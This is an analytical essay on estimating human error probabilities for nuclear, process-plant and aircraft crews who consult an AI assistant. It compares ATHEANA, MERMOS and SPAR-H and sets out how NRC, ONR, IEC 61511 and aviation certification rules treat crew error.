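Analysts tend to rely on numbers even when deciding where to search. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards worried that ATHEANA demanded so much work that analysts would not attempt it, and asked for a way to screen out the actions that did not need it. In the 2007 guide's rules of thumb, which address this request, an analyst can skip the search where the HEP already exceeds about 0.3, since further bad contexts could not raise it much, and should concentrate on the actions with the highest importance measures, especially risk achievement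 worth.

Completeness is harder still to establish. The guide words help analysts be thorough, and the NRC accepts overlap in the suggestions they produce, but no analyst can show that there are only six contexts, because there is no natural limit to the ways of phrasing a question. A probability that sums over contexts has the same weakness, since it also omits the ones nobody thought of.

### Two estimates 600 times apart

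Dougherty wrote his note mainly to attack a trial calculation in an early ATHEANA report from 1996. In the example, a small coolant leak coincides with false pressure and level readings, and the crew shuts off safety injection and fails to restore it. The ATHEANA team gave the operators' failure a probability of 0.15 because the event might happen between two and six in the morning. Including the equipment failures, the team's estimate was 0.000015 core-damage events a year, which Dougherty says would have dominated most plants' risk models.

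Dougherty puts the probability of the operators' failure at 0.00025. He begins with 0.032, the probability that the crew misinterprets symptoms it has noticed, and multiplies by 6 for the hour of the night. He then multiplies by 0.5 because the technical adviser might correct the crew, and by 0.14 because extra staff arrive at the plant's support centre. He multiplies by 0.14 twice more because strong new evidence, such as rising pressure in the containment building, would reach those staff over the following hours.

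Neither figure comes from watching crews face this fault. The disagreement is about what counts as part of the context. The ATHEANA team gave no credit for later alarms, fresh people, or the procedures that plants had rewritten after Three Mile Island, and Dougherty argues convincingly that it should have. But he took his own factors from general tables, and he was defending the conclusion that the risk from such errors was negligible. He also remarks that the insights from analysing an event often depend entirely on the analyst.

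An assistant would undermine the assumptions that make his estimate so low. All three factors of 0.14 apply only if the people in the support centre can form their own view. If they consult the same assistant and accept the same mistaken diagnosis, each factor becomes 1 and the estimate rises from 0.00025 to about 0.1. The last row of the table describes this situation, and this rough calculation shows that it belongs near the top of the list.

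Dougherty also objects to the phrase "error-forcing context", because if the context forces the action, the operator had no chance of success and made no error, and if success was possible, nothing forced the action. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also wanted a different term, because it had found a passage in which an error-forcing context might not make the unsafe act any more likely. The dispute is partly about wording, but analysts who disagree about what counts as an error-forcing context will produce different lists.

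Little is known about how much the lists would differ. The Halden study could not show whether a second team would have found the same scenarios, because nearly every method had only one team. *Modeling analyses and data in human reliability* describes an effort to make EDF's MERMOS more reproducible by giving analysts worked examples. No study appears to have compared separate teams' analyses of a control-room assistant.

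### Probabilities for whole stories

After making a list, analysts who use ATHEANA or MERMOS estimate human error probabilities (HEPs). In ATHEANA's eighth step, the NRC has experts meet, in one room if possible, to discuss the evidence for each context. Each expert gives an HEP with a range of uncertainty, and the group then agrees on a consensus value. Hildebrandt's wiki describes ATHEANA as "qualitative to semi-quantitative", which fits its early years better than the 2007 guide. In 1999 the advisory committee judged that the qualitative part was at an advanced stage but the quantitative part needed significant development.

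In MERMOS, the analyst writes short stories of how the whole crew could fail and gives each one a probability. *Advanced Thermal Hydraulic Simulations for Human Reliability Analysis* (Dawson, Rychkov and colleagues, 2016) describes this probability as the product of three terms: the chance that the situation arises, the chance that the crew then operates in a particular way, and the chance that it does not change course in time. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the stories and includes a residual term for stories that nobody wrote.

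In one of EDF's stories, steam from a small leak sets off a fire alarm. The operators prioritize the fire procedures and do not start safety injection before the core uncovers. The chance that they fail to change course is 0.9 if they have 25 to 35 minutes, 0.3 if they have 35 to 45 minutes, and 0.01 if they have more than an hour and a half. In EDF's catalogue, the whole story had a probability of 0.22 with the reactor at power. Dawson and colleagues then ran 44,592 simulations of the leak and found that crews would usually have far more time than the catalogue assumed, which lowered the probability to 0.0052.

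This fortyfold correction came entirely from physics. The round values for changing course stayed the same, and nobody checked them against how crews behave. Still, the example shows that evidence can revise the probability assigned to a whole scenario, and that some of this evidence may be easy to get.

The same form suits the assistant. Suppose that the ambiguous alarms lead to a misleading reply one time in five, that the crew then waits for an instrument technician half the time, and that it has 40 minutes before the core uncovers. With EDF's value of 0.3 for not changing course, the story's probability is

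0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03.

With two hours available, the last term would be 0.01 and the result 0.001. The first two inputs are invented, and EDF meant its values for a crew distracted by a fire alarm, not one reassured by a chatbot. But the number refers to a specific sequence of events, and an observer in a simulator could see whether it occurred. Hollnagel's objection to decomposition still partly applies to MERMOS, because it multiplies probabilities. However, its terms are stages in one course of events, each conditional on the one before, which is much closer to how he thinks failures happen.

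### From search to number

In *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, Hildebrandt treats qualitative and numerical analysis as stages of one job, with ATHEANA first, then IDHEAS-ECA, then SPAR-H. He puts ATHEANA first partly because its main strength is handling errors of commission, and partly because its contexts, unlike SPAR-H's multipliers, can represent an operator's error that depends on both the advice and the response to it.

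That difference causes trouble at the last handover. Suppose the search has found that one failed sensor could mislead both the panel and the assistant. SPAR-H has multipliers for factors such as stress, complexity and procedures, but none accounts for two sources agreeing because they share a fault. The analyst would also have to run SPAR-H separately for each context and weight the results by how often each context arises. The sequence gives no source for those weights, and without them the analyst cannot combine the separate HEPs into h.

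Asking experts to judge each context as a whole, as in ATHEANA's eighth step, would preserve more of what the search found. But the NRC's guide allows this only if the experts have relevant experience or knowledge, which they still lack for AI advice in nuclear work. A panel could give an opinion about a crew misled by an assistant, but opinions of that kind can differ by a factor of 600. Simulator trials of the few worst contexts would give the experts evidence to judge from, and the search shows which contexts to stage.

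Another reason to do the search first is that its findings could lead the plant to change the control room. If the plant starts sending the pressure reading to the assistant automatically, operators can no longer leave it out, and an h that experts had estimated beforehand would describe the old control room.

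## What nuclear, process-plant and aircraft rules ask for

Whether anyone has to choose a value for h depends partly on the regulator. American nuclear guidance calls for a probability, while process-plant standards limit how much risk reduction a company may claim for its operators' actions. Aircraft certification relies on design reviews and tests with pilots rather than a probability for crew error.

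### American nuclear plants

Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), describes one way for a plant to show that its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is sound enough to support a regulatory decision. The NRC lists the analyses that make up a PRA and considers a PRA incomplete if it lacks any of them. One is human reliability analysis (HRA), which identifies human failure events and supplies their probabilities. A purely qualitative study of the control-room assistant, however good, could not replace HRA.

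The guide is voluntary, and a plant may use another approach that it can justify. But companies with a combined licence, which covers both building and operating a reactor, must by law have a PRA and upgrade it every four years until the reactor closes permanently. Other plants use PRAs to support requests, for example to change how often they test equipment.

The detailed requirements are in a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. The NRC's guide endorses the 2009 edition, with some exceptions. In 2024 the American Nuclear Society announced a newer edition that expands two of the HRA requirements (*ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard*). In August 2025 the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, still showed the guide's 2020 revision as the latest, so the guide did not yet cover the newer edition.

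A plant that wanted to use Hildebrandt's event tree for AI advice might have to meet the special peer-review requirements that the NRC endorses for newly developed PRA methods, since the tree would probably count as one.

For advice on doing the HRA well, the guide refers analysts to the NRC's 2005 *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, which is the source of the first-pass minimum of 0.1 for crew actions. Such screening values let analysts avoid detailed work on unimportant actions, and the NRC notes that 0.5 is often appropriate. In the invented plant, core damage by this route would occur 0.00001 times a year with a value of 0.1 and 0.00005 times a year with 0.5.

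At the screening stage, a separate minimum of about 0.05 applies to the combined probability of all the human failures in one sequence. Suppose the invented crew could also save the core by restarting a backup pump, and has a 0.05 probability of failing at each action. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0025, but the analyst would have to enter 0.05, twenty times as much. This seems about right for a crew that asks the same assistant about both actions. The NRC tells analysts to suspect dependence where the same people act on the same cues within a short time, or where one interpretation of the accident could carry over to the next decision.

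A value of 0.1 may not be cautious, however. The NRC also wants a screening value to be no lower than the worst result a detailed analysis could be expected to give. The dermatologists who used CORA were wrong in 17% of decisions. If an analyst thought crews might do as badly, 0.1 would be too low even for a first pass. In any case, the analyst must do a detailed assessment of failures that contribute significantly to the risk.

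An analyst who lacks data must still give a value. The NRC recommends interviews, walk-throughs and simulator sessions, and suggests testing whether extreme values would change the result. If they would not, a written argument about the uncertainty can be enough. For a confusing accident that crews seldom practise and only a fast crew could handle in time, the NRC considers an error probability of 0.5 or even 1 reasonable. An analyst who knows little about the assistant should therefore use a high value or a wide range in the PRA.

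The NRC is stricter about crediting helpful actions. Analysts should not normally count on anything that crews have no procedure for or have not trained on. If the assistant suggested a way to cool the core that was outside the procedures, analysts would normally give the plant no credit for it in the PRA. Harmful improvisation gets less attention. In 2005, errors of commission were generally "beyond PRA practice", although the NRC accepted that some issues might require including them. A PRA that followed common practice could therefore omit both the assistant's best suggestions and its most dangerous ones.

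### British nuclear plants and limits on claimed reliability

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives numbers a smaller role. Its guide for inspectors, *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), states that "Not all safety cases require quantification". Whether one does depends on the type of facility, its complexity and the level of risk. ONR still expects a qualitative analysis of every task that matters to safety, in proportion to the task's importance, and any human error probability has to be based on that analysis.

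Where a safety case does contain HEPs, ONR expects a human performance limiting value. This is a floor below which an analyst may not take the combined probability of the human failures in a sequence, however small the calculated figure. It allows for influences that affect everybody at once, such as a heavy workload or a poor safety culture, and for errors that nobody predicted. If P is the calculated probability and L the limiting value, the analyst enters whichever is larger:

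P(entered) = max(P, L).

Suppose L is 0.0001 and the sequence contains three human failures with probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, after allowing for dependence. Their product, 0.000004, is below L, so the analyst enters 0.0001. The analyst doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 0.000004 or 0.00004, because the entry would be the same. It would also stay the same if the plant bought an assistant that made one of the failures ten times less likely.

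A floor limits how low an estimate can go, but an estimate above it can still be too low. If the assistant misled the crew at all three steps and the true probability were 0.01, entering 0.0001 would understate the risk a hundredfold. ONR therefore wants analysts to work out the direct links between failures before they apply a limiting value, rather than use the limit as a shortcut. The floor has no effect on a single action with an h of 0.05. It matters mostly when an analyst multiplies the error probabilities of several human checks, such as those by an operator, a supervisor and an emergency centre that may all have consulted the same assistant.

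ONR leaves plants to justify their limiting values, but it suggests that inspectors look closely at any single or combined HEP below 0.00001. It also expects HEPs to be repeatable, so that a second analyst would get a similar result. The analysts in the Halden study would have had trouble meeting that expectation, because their estimates for one event differed by up to a factor of a hundred.

The British approach also weakens the case for assuming that the crew always fails. With the event tree's illustrative tube-rupture figures, the sequence stayed below a limit of 0.0001 a year even on that assumption. ONR warns inspectors about such arguments, which depend on the analyst having found all the human errors and the links between them, and ignore the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An inspector could accept the arithmetic and still ask why the plant computer does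 not send the missing pressure reading to the assistant automatically.

British law also requires employers to consider people acting outside their procedures and training. A plant that has never approved a chatbot might therefore still need to consider an operator who consults one on a personal phone.

### Process plants and the factor of ten

Chemical plants and refineries commonly use layer of protection analysis, a simplified form of risk calculation. The analyst estimates how often something will go wrong, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each independent layer of protection will fail when needed. If the result is above the company's target, the company adds an automatic safety system reliable enough to bring it down to the target. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems, sorts them into safety integrity levels (SILs) by their probability of failing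 when needed. That probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 for SIL 1, and between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for SIL 2.

An operator who responds to an alarm can count as a protection layer, usually with a failure probability of 0.1. This limit comes partly from the equipment, because most alarms run on the plant's ordinary control system, and IEC 61511 allows a company to claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protection layer in that system. *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, requires at least safety integrity level (SIL) 1 for any alarm and response that a company claims will reduce risk more than tenfold. The whole function, including the operator's response, must then fail less than one time in ten.

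Not all practitioners use the usual figure. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that some take no credit for operators and others claim more than a factor of ten. The choice can change what the company has to build. Suppose the invented plant were a chemical works with the same failure rates and a target of 0.0000005 accidents a year. Equipment failures alone would cause 0.0001 accidents a year, 200 times the target. Without credit for the operators, the automatic system could fail at most once in 200 demands, which requires SIL 2. With a credit of ten, it could fail once in 20 demands, and SIL 1 would be enough.

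The cap removes most of the need for precision, because the analyst enters 0.1 whether the crew's error probability is 0.02 or 0.08. In the earlier example, h rose from 0.03 to 0.054 as crews grew more trusting of their assistant, and that rise would not have changed the credit. The company still needs reason to believe that crews fail no more than one time in ten. It could be 95% confident of this if 29 crews in a row succeeded in a realistic simulator. If one crew failed, it would need 46 crews in total. Such trials are large by nuclear standards, but possible.

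The evidence has to come from the specific accident being assessed. Half the Halden crews were late in the complex tube rupture, so a company could claim nothing for them in that accident, even though nearly all the crews succeeded in the ordinary version. The 0.1 also has to include the chance that the alarm fails. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a tank's level sensor failed, so the operator never got the high-level alarm that should have warned of the overfilling.

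An assistant makes the independence condition harder to meet. According to The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, the alarm may not share transmitters, communication networks or other hardware with whatever caused the problem. Suppose a faulty pressure transmitter led the control system to shut off the cooling. If the assistant reads the same transmitter and tells the crew the pressure is normal, the crew's response is no longer an independent layer. The company would lose the whole credit for that response, and the estimated accident rate before counting any automatic system would rise from 0.00001 to 0.0001 a year.

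A process-safety engineer might object to the invented plant's design before considering the assistant. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* advises that an operator's response should never be the last line of defence against serious harm, but in the invented plant it is. An automatic system that brought in the alternative cooling would make h much less important, whether or not anyone could estimate it.

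### Aircraft and the crew that always copes

The main safety rule for the systems of large aircraft is 25.1309 in both the American and European regulations. It limits how often a failure may happen according to how bad it would be. A failure that would normally destroy the aircraft must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A failure that only adds noticeably to the crew's workload, which the rules class as "major", may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours.

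These figures apply to equipment. In the guidance that accompanies the rule, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that quantifying the probability of crew error is not currently feasible. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) follows the same approach in its own guidance, revised in 2024 as Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B. If a safety analysis relies on the pilots to deal with a failure, the manufacturer has to check that they will get a warning, will recognise it, and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Pilots and human-factors specialists review the case, and complicated cases may need simulator or flight tests. If the action passes, the manufacturer treats it as successful in the analysis; otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

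Under aviation rules, either h in the risk model is effectively 0 or the design is unacceptable. This avoids the reference-class problem because nobody claims to know a rate, but treating a checked action as certain to succeed is a stronger assumption than any HEP.

A second rule, 25.1302, deals with crew error more directly. The manufacturer must show that qualified, trained pilots can safely perform all the tasks the equipment is intended for. Any equipment behaviour that matters to the flight must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must allow the crew to intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help pilots manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service. A manufacturer can support its case with design descriptions, analysis, and trials in mock-ups, simulators and aircraft.

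The control-room assistant would have difficulty meeting this rule, even though nobody would ask for h. An assistant is hard to call predictable if its figures change with the wording of the question, as those of Idaho National Laboratory's assistant did. One limited to a list of faults would be much more likely to meet the rule. The manufacturer would also have to put crews in a simulator, have the assistant give them a wrong diagnosis, and see whether they noticed and recovered.

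Such trials are a good way to find design flaws but weak evidence about rare failures. If ten crews all recovered from the wrong diagnosis, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. An evaluator who records only "pass" has made an unstated judgment about how often crews will fail.

### Whether a number is necessary

Defenders who call HEPs necessary are right about PRAs, but regulators make some safety decisions without them. Authorities certify aircraft without an HEP, and ONR accepts some safety cases with no quantification. Even in a PRA, the NRC lets analysts assess many of the less important hazards qualitatively, and it excludes sabotage from the human failure events.

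The reply is that an error contributes to risk whether or not anyone counts it. Suppose an aircraft system fails once in 100,000 flight hours and the pilots can easily correct the failure. The manufacturer classes the failure as major, and the system meets aircraft rules. But if pilots mishandle the failure one time in a hundred and the aircraft then crashes, the failure causes a crash once in 10 million flight hours, which is a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures.

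Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX similarly relied on an assumption about pilots. One faulty sensor could make the plane's automatic trim system push the nose down, and Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract this. After two crashes that killed 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the accident crews had not responded as Boeing assumed. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the trim movement, but without the many other alerts that the faulty sensor would set off. An explicit HEP might have prompted someone to ask what would happen if one crew in ten responded wrongly. It might also have been far too low, since it would have come from the same tests. A more realistic simulation would have helped with or without an HEP.

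The reply therefore shows that a safety decision has to account for crew error, but a probability is only one way to do so. A plant can also remove the crew's task, add an automatic system, or set a pessimistic cap on how much it relies on the crew. It needs an estimate of h when it relies on the crew for more than the cap allows, or when it has to add the crew's failures to other risks and compare the total with a limit.

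Aviation can also do without human error probabilities more easily than the nuclear industry can. Airlines fly tens of millions of flights a year, and regulators learn from incidents in which crews nearly failed. This experience quickly tests the assumption that pilots will cope, sometimes through fatal accidents. Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for experience to correct optimistic assumptions in the same way, so analysts have more reason to state those assumptions as numbers and test them in simulators.

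### No specific rule for operators who use language models

No nuclear or aviation regulator appears to have stated in 2025 or 2026 how much credit a plant or an airline may take for a crew that consults a language model. The consultation on trustworthy AI in aviation that EASA opened in November 2025 covers assurance and human factors but does not appear to propose error probabilities for crews.

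Existing rules apply in the meantime. The NRC expects a PRA to represent the plant as its staff actually operate it, so a plant whose crews routinely consult an assistant could not defend an HEP that ignores the practice. ONR's guide is not specific to any technology, and it suggests that inspectors take special care with HEPs where a plant uses new technology. If an analyst takes an HEP from a database, the plant has to show that the circumstances behind the data were similar enough to its own. For a crew in free conversation with a chatbot, that would currently rule out nearly every published value.

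A plant that tries to avoid the question by calling the assistant optional and claiming no benefit from it would still need some evidence that the assistant does not make crews worse. If crews fail one time in twenty without it and one time in ten with it, keeping h at 0.05 understates the risk by half. A simulator trial with a control group could supply the evidence, but it would need more than 400 crew runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05 to 0.10.

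Most plants could not run a trial of that size, but they could keep better track of which human actions depend on the assistant. ONR recommends a schedule that lists every human action on which the safety case relies, along with the equipment, procedures and training that support it. If the schedule also listed the assistant and its software version, a supplier update would prompt someone to review the actions that depend on the assistant.
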